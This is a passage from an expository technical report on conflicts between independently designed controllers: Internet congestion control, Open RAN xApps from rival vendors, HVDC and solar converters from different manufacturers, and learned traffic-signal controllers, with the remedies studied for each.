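- It must assess whether the new controller could starve other flows.
- It must examine the effects on both short and long flows.
- It should count added delay and packet loss as harm, as well as lost capacity.

The guidelines set no general limit on how much harm is acceptable, and a new controller doesn't have to share equally with CUBIC. The IETF community weighs the evidence case by case. A controller without evidence from Internet-scale use can normally be published only as experimental, and experimental controllers should not become a default.

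These rules govern only what the IETF publishes. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that developers can deploy a controller without waiting for publication, and give CUBIC and BBR as examples. CUBIC was already used for a significant fraction of Internet connections before anyone submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015, and it became a proposed standard only in 2023. *BBR Congestion Control Draft* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026) reports that Google was using BBRv3 for its public TCP traffic by March 2024, seven months before an IETF working group adopted BBR. In March 2026 the BBR specification was still a draft, intended for experimental status.

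The working group's charter, reproduced in the IETF's *Congestion Control Working Group (ccwg) Internet Drafts*, excludes assessing whether particular software follows the standards. A mobile network operator can refuse to install a control application, but nobody has that power over every sender on the Internet.

Competition can also reward a controller for taking bandwidth from other flows. Mishra and colleagues argue that CUBIC displaced its predecessor, New Reno, partly because it took bandwidth from New Reno flows, which left operators who cared about throughput little choice but to switch. In its principles, the IETF warns against this kind of "arms race". Link operators can limit the damage by giving flows separate queues, so that a sender who floods the link mostly delays its own packets. However, Duke and Fairhurst caution that designers of controllers for general use cannot assume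 that links will have such queues.

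## Control applications from different vendors in one mobile network

A mobile network has an operator that decides what control software to install and can switch any of it off, whereas nobody owns all the senders that share an Internet link. Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from interchangeable parts, lets the operator run control applications from several vendors at once. These applications may adjust the same base stations, although none of the vendors has seen the others' designs.

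### Base stations, controller platforms and applications

A radio access network (RAN) connects phones to the rest of a mobile network. It consists of base stations and the software that runs them, and a single vendor has usually supplied both. Open RAN divides each base station into a radio unit near the antenna and two units that process signals and data. The interfaces between these units are published, so an operator can buy the units separately. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, a consortium of operators, vendors, system integrators and universities, writes the specifications.

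Two controller platforms collect measurements from the base stations and send back commands. Applications running on these platforms choose the commands. xApps run on the faster platform and act on timescales of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while rApps run on the slower one. An application might set transmit power, decide which cell serves a phone, or divide the resource blocks, the units of radio capacity that a base station assigns to users.

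*xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) explains that developers must train and validate a learned xApp offline before publishing it, and nobody can modify it afterwards. Its policy is therefore frozen, like those of the sellers that researchers swapped between training runs in the pricing experiments. Operators also can't easily predict which applications will be active at the same time, so even xApps that trained together are unlikely to run together.

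### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The alliance distinguishes three types of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications control the same setting. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives the example of an xApp that assigns a phone to one cell just before another assigns it to a different cell. Only the second command takes effect, and the first xApp may incorrectly assess what its own command did.

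In an indirect conflict, the applications control different settings that are known to affect the same thing. One xApp might tilt an antenna while another changes the cell individual offset, a bonus that makes phones favour a particular cell. Both changes move the boundary at which phones switch cells, so it can shift back and forth as each xApp reacts to the other.

In an implicit conflict, control applications interfere with each other through a connection that is hard to observe. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a load-balancing xApp that moves phones from a crowded cell to neighbouring cells while an energy-saving xApp lowers those cells' transmit power, leaving the phones with a poor signal.

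Researchers don't use the labels "indirect" and "implicit" consistently. Wadud (2024) complains that some studies treat the antenna tilt example as implicit, though the alliance itself uses it to illustrate an indirect conflict. The distinction matters because an operator can watch for a known connection in advance but will usually discover a hidden one only after performance drops.

### The PACIFISTA experiments

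*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) measured direct conflicts on an emulated network. The network ran on Colosseum, a facility that reproduces radio conditions electronically, in this case those of a district of Rome. One base station served six users, all within 50 metres of it. The xApps divided 50 resource blocks among broadband and two lighter kinds of traffic.

With only a throughput application running, median broadband throughput was about 4 Mbps. With only an energy-saving application running, broadband got about 5 of the 50 blocks. When both ran, the allocation kept swinging back and forth, and throughput fell to about half its level under the throughput application alone. Broadband also used more blocks than it had under the energy-saving application alone, so neither application met its goal.

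Neither application had learned its behaviour. Each drew a new allocation at random every 250 milliseconds around a fixed average, which differed between the two. Neither considered the state of the network or the other's commands. The experiment clearly shows what happens when two programs keep overwriting one setting, but it is not evidence about the harm from separate training, because training these programs together would have changed nothing.

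The table shows further results for applications of this kind. The percentages are changes from the throughput application running alone.

| Second application | Resource blocks for broadband | Broadband throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Sets similar allocations | −8.6% | −16.4% |
| Sets much smaller allocations | −25.9% | −31.8% |

The first row gives the paper's 16% loss between applications with similar goals, where "similar goals" means similar random draws. The second row gives its figure of up to 30%, for the same pair of applications as in the first experiment, where the loss was about half. Brach del Prever and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the earlier figure compares medians and this one may compare averages.

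Other traffic sometimes gained what broadband lost. In the first row, traffic that needs very short delays got 51% more blocks, and its queue shrank by 84%.

Brach del Prever and colleagues also studied three xApps trained by reinforcement learning to pursue the same goal through different settings. These xApps generally behaved more alike than the most mismatched random applications did. However, the paper gives no throughput figures for two of them running together.

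### Separately trained applications with the same goal

Cinemre and colleagues made such a measurement in a simulation with four radio units and 16 moving users. One xApp learned to set transmit power while each user had an equal share of the resource blocks. The other learned to assign the blocks while power was divided equally. Both xApps were rewarded for the total data transmitted, so, as in Hanabi, neither could gain at the other's expense.

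Running the two xApps together lowered performance in every condition tested. The loss was 5% with light traffic and slow-moving users, and 16% with heavy traffic and fast-moving ones. (The 16% loss reported in PACIFISTA is a separate result.) The power xApp sometimes assigned power to a block that the other xApp had not assigned to any user. In other cases, a user received many blocks but little power on them.

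Each xApp had trained with the other resource evenly divided, but this changed once the second xApp was active. Aurora, the congestion controller that trained alone on a link, had a similar problem when it shared a link with other senders.

### Training the applications together

Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci proposed one remedy, team learning, in 2022. The xApps train together and take each other's decisions into account. Adamczyk and Kliks report that this led to higher throughput and fewer lost packets than when the xApps worked independently.

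Team learning requires each vendor to design its product to interpret the other products' decisions, and to adapt it when the number of products changes. The applications also have to exchange their actions, which takes more communication as more of them join. Vendors that release separately trained products may have no opportunity to do any of this. The reported gains are for xApps that stayed with their training partners, so an operator that later replaced one with a rival vendor's product could lose the benefit.

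The other remedies take finished products as they are.

### Testing products before installation

PACIFISTA is also the name of the software that Brach del Prever and colleagues built to predict conflicts. It works as follows:

1. The operator runs each application in a sandbox, such as an emulator or an isolated part of the network, and records its settings and the resulting performance. It repeats this for each set of conditions of interest.
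2. For each pair of applications, the software compares the two sets of records and calculates a distance for each measure of performance.
3. It averages these distances into a severity score.
4. It installs applications in the operator's order of priority, leaving out any whose severity score with an installed application exceeds the operator's tolerance.

The distance in the second step is

d = √[ (1/L) · ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx ]

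where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each application's measurements that are at or below x, and L is the range of the measurements. The distance is 0 if the records are identical and approaches 1 if they are far apart. For the two applications with similar allocations, it was 0.13 for throughput and 0.29 for the length of the queue, which gives a severity of 0.21. For the mismatched pair, the severity was 0.59. A tolerance of 0.25 would therefore allow the pair that lost 16% of its throughput and exclude the pair that lost 32%.

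The operator needs enough test data and a list of the settings each product controls, but not the product's code. Brach del Prever and colleagues collected at least 3,000 samples per application for each kind of traffic.

The severity score counts similar behaviour as compatible. This is reasonable when two applications control the same setting, but not when their actions have to complement each other. Two pump controllers that both draw water in the morning would have a severity of 0 and clash every day. PACIFISTA can also record applications while they run together, which would reveal such a clash, but ten products form 45 pairs, and each pair needs testing under every set of conditions.

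One published score also looks wrong. Two applications have a score of 0.00 with each other, which would mean they behaved identically, but their scores with a third application are 0.33 and 0.59. If they had behaved identically, those two scores would be equal. An operator relying on the 0.00 would install both applications without further checks.

### Settling clashes while the network is running

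Adamczyk and Kliks designed a system that intercepts every command from an application before it reaches a base station. To find direct conflicts, it checks whether another command is already in effect for the same setting and the same phone or cell. To find indirect ones, it uses a list of settings that affect the same part of the network's operation. For implicit conflicts, it waits until performance drops and looks for commands that repeatedly came shortly before such drops. The system needs information about what each command changes and for how long, but not about how the application chose it.

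When commands clash, the system follows the operator's order of priority. Adamczyk and Kliks simulated this with 19 base stations, 380 users and two control applications, or xApps. One adjusted the rules for switching phones between cells, to prevent dropped connections and needless switching. The other spread the load between cells. When the first xApp had priority, the number of switches fell by more than 7%, but more calls failed to connect because busy cells couldn't shed their load. When the second had priority, the number of calls that failed to connect fell by more than 7%, but switches and dropped connections increased.

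Cinemre and colleagues describe more elaborate kinds of arbitration. In one, a simulated copy of the network scores each proposed command before it takes effect, but this may take too long for a platform that has to act within a second. Another builds on the Nash welfare function to look for a setting that meets as many applications' service targets as possible. The operator applies one rule to every application, so the normative disagreement seen in the bargaining games cannot arise. But the method needs reliable predictions of how each setting will affect performance, and these are hard to make in a changing network.

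Checking for conflicts also becomes harder as applications multiply. Wadud and colleagues calculate that 20 xApps with five shared settings would produce about 10,000 entries to check in every control interval. They trained neural networks that classified conflicts with nearly perfect accuracy in less than a third of the time that fixed rules took. Those results come from synthetic conflicts and simulations.

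### Switching between products or merging them

A scheduler can avoid some conflicts between xApps by switching them on and off. Cinemre and colleagues trained one that chooses which xApps should be active based on the average speed of users and the amount of traffic. It doesn't need access to the xApps' code, but it has to be trained with them on a model of the network.

When the scheduler could run only one or both of the two trained xApps, it did better than leaving both on but worse than running either alone. Cinemre and colleagues then added two simple applications that divide power and blocks equally. The scheduler then outperformed every other arrangement, probably because it could pair each trained xApp with the equal division it had trained with and choose whichever pairing suited the current conditions.

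Erdol, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *xApp Distillation*, go further and replace the products with a single program:

1. Vendors train their xApps separately, and the operator buys them.
2. The operator runs each one alone on its own network and records how it responds to each situation.
3. It trains a new neural network to reproduce these responses.
4. It installs the new network in place of the original products.

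In the simulation, one xApp chose cells and assigned resource blocks, while the other chose cells and set transmit power. A merged program did all three. When users needed at least 10 Mbps, the merged program had 83% fewer outages than a pair of xApps trained as a team. When they needed 50 Mbps, it had a third fewer outages than a pair trained separately. Team training worked better than separate training but not as well as merging. Both pairs ran under a rule that discarded one of two clashing commands and reversed commands that made performance worse, so the rule may account for some of the difference between the pairs and the merged program.

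Erdol and colleagues assume the operator knows nothing about how the products work inside. But their training formula uses the numerical values each product assigns to all its possible actions, and a commercial product might reveal only the action it chose. Both xApps also learned from the same kind of reward. An operator that merged a throughput application with an energy-saving one would still have to decide how much weight to give each goal.

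### The state of the specifications in 2026

Adamczyk and Kliks noted that in 2022 the O-RAN ALLIANCE's specifications listed the types of conflict but left methods of detecting and resolving them for later study. The alliance published its first technical report on conflict mitigation in October 2024. According to its *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024*, that report covers only conflicts between xApps over the E2 interface, which carries their commands to base stations.

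Two rounds of documents in 2026 added to this work. The February round, described in the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026), included a new version of the faster platform's architecture, with improved "E2 Guidance" services. A design by O-RAN SC, an open-source software community for these networks, illustrates what such guidance can do. Before sending a command, an xApp can query a conflict manager to check whether the command would clash with another. The query is optional, but the manager receives all commands either way.

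The July round extended the work to rApps. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) lists a first report on detecting, arbitrating and mitigating conflicts over R1, the interface rApps use. It also lists the second version of a study on conflicts between the policies that the slower platform sends to the faster one.

These reports and studies analyse problems and recommend solutions, but they don't establish one method that every product must follow. Santos notes in *O-RAN Forensics* that the alliance recognises the need for conflict mitigation but has no standardised way of achieving it. A standard could define how products report a clash and who resolves it, but the right balance between speed and energy use would still differ between operators.

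### Evidence from testbeds and from commercial networks

All the effects measured so far come from emulation or simulation. PACIFISTA ran real base-station software over emulated radio channels, and the other studies simulated the whole network. Researchers built or adapted the applications themselves, so none of these experiments paired commercial products from rival vendors.

Wadud and colleagues explain why better evidence is hard to get. Most xApps are not open source, and operators can't risk provoking failures in a live network. Even when several xApps run together, a conflict may appear only under particular traffic and timing conditions.

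The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *News & Events* reported in April 2026 that multiple operators were deploying networks based on its specifications. An operator can deploy such a network without running competing vendors' xApps on the same base stations, so these deployments don't show how often conflicts occur. The size of the problem in commercial networks is unknown. Operators might avoid most conflicts by choosing products carefully, or they might see worse results than the laboratories did once they run dozens of applications instead of two.

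### Is it a social dilemma if one operator owns the network?

In an invented example, users request 4 Mbps of broadband data, each resource block carries 0.2 Mbps, and any data the base station can't send immediately is lost. Two applications take turns setting the number of blocks. The throughput application's preferred setting is 30 and the energy-saving application's is 6, but either could choose 16 as a compromise. The table shows the average throughput and average number of blocks used.

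| | Energy application sets 16 | Energy application sets 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Throughput application sets 16** | 3.2 Mbps, 16 blocks | 2.2 Mbps, 11 blocks |
| **Throughput application sets 30** | 3.6 Mbps, 23 blocks | 2.6 Mbps, 18 blocks |

If the first application is rewarded only for throughput and the second only for saving blocks, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The throughput application does better by setting 30 and the energy application by setting 6, whatever the other does. Together these choices produce 2.6 Mbps with 18 blocks, although 3.2 Mbps with 16 blocks would be better for both.

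The operator, however, pays for the energy and also loses customers if the service is slow. As a single party with both aims, it can fix the number of blocks at 16. The applications' rewards therefore form a dilemma, but no owner gains from defecting. The operator's difficulty is finding out how the applications affect each other and deciding which trade-off it wants.

Priority alone may not produce a good trade-off. If the operator always favours one application, the result is either 4 Mbps with 30 blocks or 1.2 Mbps with 6. Neither application proposes 16 blocks, so a system that only chooses between their commands can't select that setting. A method that searches for new settings could, if its predictions were accurate enough.

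Ownership also doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The needs of the operator's customers may conflict, as when broadband users lose capacity to traffic that needs short delays. The operator can decide between them, but some will be worse off. Vendors have their own interests too, and one whose sales depend on how well its xApp performs on a single measure has a reason to build it to keep overriding other xApps. An operator can weaken that incentive by judging each xApp on how the whole network performs while the others are running.

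## Power converters from different manufacturers on one grid

Power converters can disturb one another even when each is only holding its own voltage or current steady, and the resulting oscillations benefit neither the converters' owners nor their manufacturers. Control applications in a mobile network, by contrast, clash when they pursue different targets or overwrite each other's commands.

### What a converter regulates

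A converter changes electricity between direct current (DC), which flows one way, and alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. Solar panels produce DC, so a solar farm feeds the AC grid through converters, usually called inverters. A high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) link has a converter station at each end. Grid companies use such links for long undersea cables, where AC would lose too much power.

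Software controls when the electronic switches in a converter open and close. *Analysis and Identification of Controller Interaction and Limitation in VSC-HVDC Grid* (Dewangan and Bahirat, 2019) describes the usual control loops. The phase-locked loop tracks the AC grid's voltage cycle to keep the converter in step with it. An outer loop holds power or voltage at its target by setting how much current should flow. An inner loop, about ten times faster, adjusts the converter's voltage until that current flows.

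The inner and outer loops normally use the same rule, called proportional-integral control:

correction = K_P · e + K_I · (e added up over time)

Here e is the gap between the target and the measurement. K_P sets how strongly the loop responds to the present gap, and K_I sets how strongly it responds to a gap that persists. An engineer chooses these two numbers, called gains, for each loop.

Engineers therefore generally design and tune these controllers rather than train them by reinforcement learning. According to Zheng and Chai (2022), in *Measurement of the Interactions and Stability of MTDC Systems*, engineers would rather adjust the parameters of a simple controller than install a complicated new one. Liu, Shetgaonkar and Lekić (2023), in *Interoperability of classical and advanced controllers in MMC based MTDC power system*, tested three kinds of more advanced controller on a simulated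 DC grid and found that they could work alongside ordinary ones if properly tuned. These advanced controllers calculate their actions from equations that describe the converter, so they don't learn from rewards either. The learning programs in the electricity-market simulations set prices, not voltages. None of the studies and incidents below involved a controller known to have learned its rule by reinforcement learning.

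Manufacturers keep their control code secret because it accounts for much of a converter's commercial value. Mugambi, Darii and colleagues (2024), in *Methodologies for offshore wind power plants stability analysis*, call the control algorithm the manufacturers' core intellectual property and expect it to remain so, especially in Europe. Manufacturers therefore give grid companies a sealed model, a program that reproduces the converter's behaviour in a simulation without revealing how it works.

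### How two stable converters can be unstable together

An ordinary resistor carries more current when the voltage across it rises, and it turns the energy of an oscillation into heat. A converter that draws constant power does the opposite. Power is voltage times current, so when the voltage rises, the control loops reduce the current. For small changes, its resistance is

change in voltage / change in current = −V / I

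A station that draws 600 megawatts at 600 kilovolts takes 1,000 amperes, so it behaves like a resistance of −600 ohms and adds energy to an oscillation instead of absorbing it. This calculation holds for slow changes in voltage. When the voltage changes faster, the control loops respond late, and the delay can make a helpful correction harmful or a harmful one helpful. The same converter may therefore damp oscillations at one frequency and amplify them at another.

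Suppose a simplified series circuit has a grid resistance of 0.5 ohm, and each of two converters acts as a resistance of −0.3 ohm at the frequency where the circuit tends to oscillate. Over t seconds, the size of an oscillation is multiplied by e^(−Rt/2L), where R is the total resistance and L is the inductance. The table uses an inductance of 0.05 henry.

| Converters connected | Total resistance | Size after one second, starting from 1 |
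|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 ohm | 0.007 |
| Either one | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 ohm | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1 ohm | 2.7 |

Oscillations die out with either converter alone, but with both connected they grow until a converter reaches its limits or protective equipment disconnects something. Each manufacturer could test its own converter alone on this grid and truthfully report that it is stable.

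Two converters from the same maker would fail in the same way, because their resistances would also add up to −0.6 ohm. The circuit therefore explains how converters interact, but not why mixing makers might be worse than using a single one. Retuning either converter from −0.3 to −0.1 ohm would make the circuit stable by bringing the total to 0.1 ohm.

### Testing impedance at every frequency

Real grids might oscillate at many frequencies, so engineers work with impedance instead of resistance. Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current for a small oscillation at a given frequency, and it includes any delay between the two. Engineers can measure it on a sealed model by injecting a small disturbance at one frequency after another and recording the response.

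They then combine the two sides of the connection into one quantity for each frequency f:

L(f) = impedance of the grid / impedance of the converter

A stray current creates a voltage across the grid's impedance, and the converter responds to that voltage with another current. Each trip around this loop multiplies the disturbance by −L. If L is −1, the disturbance comes back unchanged and never dies out. Nyquist's full stability test plots L as a curve over all frequencies. If the grid and the converter are each stable on their own, the combination is stable only if the curve doesn't circle the point −1. With several converters, L becomes a matrix, and engineers draw a curve for each of its eigenvalues. Adding up resistances, as in the circuit above, is a shortcut that works at a frequency where the effects of inductance and capacitance cancel.

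Liao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Vendor, Multi-Terminal HVDC Systems*, applied the test to a simulated offshore grid with four stations, which they assumed came from different manufacturers. The curves circled −1, and the simulation oscillated at 630 hertz, as the test predicted. They then calculated that one of the two onshore stations had the impedance with the most influence on the curves near that frequency. Changing that station's control settings almost removed the oscillation, although the system stayed on the edge of instability. A grid company can identify the station using sealed models, but it needs the manufacturer's help to find which setting inside the station is responsible. Liao and colleagues suggest giving the manufacturer the results so that it can finish the analysis.

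### Three manufacturers' converters in the Best Paths project

The European project Best Paths tested real manufacturers' converter designs together. *Assessment of interoperability in multi-vendor VSC-HVDC systems* (Despouys, Burgos and colleagues, 2018) reports on the project's first stage and describes it as the first systematic study of its kind. Three leading manufacturers received the same specification for a converter station, and each built a sealed model from its own commercial technology. Only grid companies and universities handled the models.

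The researchers first checked each model by itself with 39 tests. No manufacturer's model passed them all, partly because the specification covered more situations than any one real project would. Success rates ranged from 74% to 87%. The researchers then limited the mixed tests to requirements that all three models could meet.

The mixed tests used five DC networks, from a simple link between two stations to a grid with five. The researchers varied:

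- the quantity each station controlled
- the strength of the AC grids and the connections between them
- the type and length of the DC cables
- which maker's converter stood at which end

In each situation they simulated events such as start-up, changes in power, voltage dips and short circuits. They analysed about 1,100 simulations of roughly 400 situations.

A simulation counted as showing an interoperability problem only if the same test worked with each manufacturer's converters alone and had worse results when they were mixed. This is the same comparison as self-play against cross-play, with manufacturers in place of training runs. The criterion also excludes failures like the one in the series circuit, where two copies of one product are already unstable. By this standard, 15% of the simulations had a problem. Some converters oscillated, and others shut down when they should have kept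 running.

Network size was a poor predictor of problems. Some short circuits on large, complicated grids caused none, while converters from certain pairs of manufacturers failed in very stable and simple conditions. In one example, two one-gigawatt stations on strong AC grids, joined by 300 kilometres of underground cable, oscillated when they came from different manufacturers.

Some failures came from features that a manufacturer had built into all its own stations. The features worked when every station had them but caused unexpected behaviour when another manufacturer's station joined. They are conventions like those of the Hanabi agents, except that engineers wrote them deliberately.

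The 15% depends on which simulations the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often a real link would fail. They picked the more realistic of the possible simulations, starting with the stable ones and moving on to harder ones. The result still shows that meeting a common specification is not enough. *Direct current grids*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's service for research results, concludes that the main manufacturers' converters are not "plug'n'play" and need technical adaptation first.

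### Which settings cause the trouble

Best Paths showed which combinations failed but seldom why. Nobody was allowed to look at all the designs, so the grid companies and universities could only guess at probable causes. Researchers who build their own models can examine individual settings.

*DC voltage stability analysis and enhancement for grid forming based MTDC systems* (Pang, Gonzalez-Torres and colleagues, 2024) examines the droop gain, which determines how much power a station adds or removes when the DC voltage changes. In the range studied, a 1% change in voltage changes the power by 5% to 10%. These gains work well with grid-following control, in which the station follows the frequency of the AC grid. With grid-forming control, in which the station sets the frequency itself, the same gains can cause instability, and a small voltage disturbance can then start a slow oscillation.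 A specification that allows both kinds of control may therefore permit a gain that suits only one of them.

Dewangan and Bahirat analyzed four connected stations and found that stability depended most on the gain of the phase-locked loop and the strength of the AC grid. A weak grid's voltage changes more than a strong grid's when a converter's current changes, so a gain tuned for a strong grid may not suit a weak one. Information about these two factors is split between the manufacturer, which knows the gain, and the grid company, which knows the grid's strength.

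### Oscillations near three Australian solar farms

Grid operators have recorded interactions between converters in service. The West Murray Zone, in the Australian state of Victoria, has plenty of sun and wind but lies far from conventional power stations, so its grid is weak. In 2020 the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) observed the voltage there rising and falling 17 times a second. The swings were small, at most 2.2% peak to peak at one major substation. Some began after a disturbance on the network and others with no obvious trigger.

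To find the cause, AEMO and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory scanned the impedance of sealed models of three solar farms, first one by one and then within a model of the surrounding grid. The results appear in AEMO's *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025). In weak sunlight, two of the farms together tended to oscillate at 23 hertz, but there was enough damping for any oscillation to die out. When the third farm connected in weak sunlight, the frequency moved to 17 hertz and the damping became negative.

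Simulations of the grid over time gave the same result. When sunlight weakened at the third farm, the system remained stable if the other two farms were in strong sun, but the oscillations grew if they were already in weak sun. Testing the third farm only in strong sun, or only while its neighbours were in strong sun, would not have revealed the problem.

A few of the plants also had a weak point of their own near 17 hertz, so interaction was not the only cause. AEMO doesn't name the manufacturers, so the incident shows that plants disturbed each other, but not necessarily that different manufacturers' designs clashed. In an earlier incident in 2018, five solar farms in the same area took part in an 8-hertz oscillation after a nearby line disconnected. AEMO ended it by having the manufacturer retune the inverters. It refers to only one manufacturer, which suggests that copies of a single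 product can run into trouble even when no other product is involved, as happened in Melting Pot's Clean Up.

The Johan Sverdrup offshore oil field is a clearer case. It receives power through two parallel HVDC links. Mugambi and colleagues report that the links' converters came from different manufacturers and that their controls interacted, causing stability problems.

However, an oscillation alone is not evidence of a clash. In the summer of 2023, Britain's grid oscillated on five days within four weeks, mostly in Scotland. *Sub-synchronous oscillations in GB* (2024), by ESO, then Britain's electricity system operator, traced the events mainly to one installation. ESO ordered it to stop, its technical team corrected the fault, and it returned to service in stages. ESO attributes a few of the other oscillations it recorded between 2021 and 2023 to interaction between controls, and the rest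 to badly tuned or faulty controls.

### Checking products without opening them

The two Chinese projects that first joined several makers' converters on one DC grid avoided most of these difficulties. Despouys and colleagues explain that one company designed the control and protection for the whole system, and the others supplied the lower-level equipment. This arrangement is the nearest engineering equivalent of joint training. Despouys and colleagues think it would not work in Europe, where makers compete and a DC grid would grow one station at a time. European grid companies instead try to predict how finished products will behave together.

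Sealed models are the cheapest way to do this. NESO, ESO's successor, has a tool that scans the impedance of such models and uses machine learning to find oscillations in hundreds of simulation results. NESO also recommends that owners of new converter-based plants study how their plant responds to sudden steps, small injected signals and a range of frequencies. The accuracy of the results depends on how closely the model matches the plant, and ESO found cases where the physical controller's settings differed from the model's.

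Tests with real control hardware avoid that mismatch. The manufacturer supplies a replica of its control cabinet, running the actual software, and engineers connect it to a real-time simulation of the grid. Engineers studied the Johan Sverdrup interactions this way. Mugambi and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for offshore grids with more converters because there are too many configurations to test. Five stations that could each come from any of three manufacturers allow 3⁵ = 243 arrangements, not counting variations in wind or faults.

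Standards can make both kinds of test easier. *Standardized control interface for HVDC SIL/HIL conformity tests* (2020), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, defines a common way to connect a manufacturer's control software or hardware to a test system. This interface lets engineers run two products together, but it doesn't ensure that they will be stable when connected.

*Towards HVDC interoperability* (Chen, Phurappa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for behaviour instead. Every converter would have to act at its DC terminals like an adjustable voltage source behind an impedance, and the grid operator would set limits on that impedance at each frequency. Manufacturers could use any code that met the limits. In the series circuit, such a rule might forbid any converter from going below −0.2 ohm. Two converters at that limit would bring the total to 0.1 ohm, which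 is stable, but a third would bring it to −0.1 ohm and make the circuit unstable. The operator therefore has to decide in advance how many converters the grid may eventually hold.

Chen and colleagues work out only the steady-state part of this scheme and leave the limits at other frequencies to separate work. Aquila, a British project, is putting the approach into practice. SSEN Transmission announced in 2025, in *World-first technology to unlock full power of HVDC power systems*, that a demonstration had succeeded and that it planned more demonstrations with equipment from Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy.

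Makers could also open part of their software. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed legal experts at makers and grid companies about this option. It concluded that existing competition and procurement law would most likely not prevent it, though experts would have to check each project.

### InterOPERA in 2026

The largest current effort is InterOPERA, a European project that runs from January 2023 to April 2027. CORDIS's *Enabling interoperability of multi-vendor HVDC grids* lists four makers of HVDC equipment, two makers of wind turbines, eight grid companies and three wind-farm developers among the project's members. *InterOPERA Enabling Interoperability of Multi‑Terminal Multi‑Vendor HVDC Grids* describes the project's test grid, which has three two-gigawatt converter stations, four switching stations, four wind-farm units and a central controller. Different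 makers supply the parts.

InterOPERA also deals with legal questions. In Best Paths, manufacturers' detailed data could not be shared with each other without consent. When a problem needed work from two manufacturers, neither could proceed, and few problems were solved. Two of the three manufacturers withdrew before the hardware tests. InterOPERA's members have therefore written a cooperation framework that sets out who is responsible for what and which information they share.

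By 2026, seven manufacturers had supplied template models and control replicas. Bonnet, Bakhshi-Jafarabadi and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing models and physical CP replicas prior to interaction studies* how two laboratories tried to run them. The software models ran together in two simulation programs without numerical conflicts, which made the first interaction tests possible. The hardware replicas worked in two real-time set-ups, but with only one manufacturer's replicas at a time. Constraints on the simulation time steps still made it difficult to combine replicas from several manufacturers. The products must run together in one simulator before researchers can learn how often they disturb each other, and the project had not yet achieved this for hardware.

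### Conflict without selfishness

A converter gains nothing by feeding an oscillation, whereas a Gathering agent gains apples by firing its beam and a sender gains bandwidth by speeding up. The converter has no reward to increase, and it responds to the voltage at its terminals by the same rule whether or not that helps neighbouring converters. The harm comes from the size and timing of the responses, which can amplify an oscillation much as a line of cars can amplify one driver's braking.

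The payoffs R, P, S and T don't describe this, because neither converter in the series circuit does anything that could count as defecting. Whether a converter's settings cause harm depends on which converter it is connected to, and at the Australian solar farms it depended on the sunlight.

Either maker can choose to retune its converter. Suppose a stable grid is worth 10 to each maker, retuning costs 1, and one retuned converter is enough to keep the grid stable.

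| | B retunes | B keeps its settings |
|---|---|---|
| **A retunes** | 9, 9 | 9, 10 |
| **A keeps its settings** | 10, 9 | 0, 0 |

This game fails two of the four conditions for a social dilemma. R should be greater than S, but both are 9 because a maker that retunes gets 9 whatever the other does. 2R should also be greater than T + S, but it is 18 and T + S is 19, because it is wasteful for both makers to retune. The makers instead face a bargaining problem over which of them retunes.

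If stability required retuning both converters, the makers would face a Stag Hunt, since each would pay for retuning only if it expected the other to do the same. A grid operator can remove that doubt by refusing to connect either product until tests show that the pair is stable.

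## Traffic signals trained as one system and cars tuned by different makers

A grid operator can refuse to connect a converter that disturbs its neighbours, and a city has similar power over its traffic signals. But carmakers have been free to sell cruise control without showing how it affects the traffic behind. Researchers usually train learned signal controllers together, while cruise-control systems from rival makers already share the road.

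### One policy for every junction

A signal controller decides which movements through a junction get a green light. When researchers train such controllers by reinforcement learning, they often treat each junction as an agent but give all the agents one policy. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) does this for nine junctions on a three-by-three grid:

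1. Each junction observes 64 numbers that describe nearby traffic, as well as the state of its own lights and its neighbours' lights.
2. The shared policy chooses one of eight light patterns, such as green for every movement from a single road.
3. Each junction earns a local reward, and the program adds the nine rewards together.
4. The learning rule updates the policy for all nine junctions at once to raise the total.

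Neighbouring junctions therefore run copies of the same controller. A controller gains nothing by pushing its queue onto the next junction, because the next junction's losses count in the same total.

*CityLight* (2024) applies a single policy to whole city districts, where junctions vary in shape and spacing. The policy converts each neighbouring junction's traffic into common terms and accounts for how far away that junction is. The table compares the policy with Advanced-MPLight, the next best method, when trained in one place and then used to run the signals in another.

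| Trained in | Tested in | Vehicles that got through | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Beijing | Chaoyang district | +31% | −20% |
| Chaoyang district | Central Beijing | +31% | −9% |
| Beijing | Jinan | +14% | −3% |
| Jinan | Beijing | +16% | −7% |

These are gains over another learned method, not over ordinary signals. The policy was trained in Beijing and tested on a new map, Jinan, but every junction there ran a copy of the same policy, so these are also self-play results.

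Traffic signals running copies of the same policy can coordinate without exchanging plans. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) describes early experiments in which a shared policy seemed to help create green waves, where successive lights turn green as a group of cars reaches them. A green wave depends on timing, so a signal controller from another training run could disrupt it even if it handled traffic at its own junction well.

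### Junctions with different controllers

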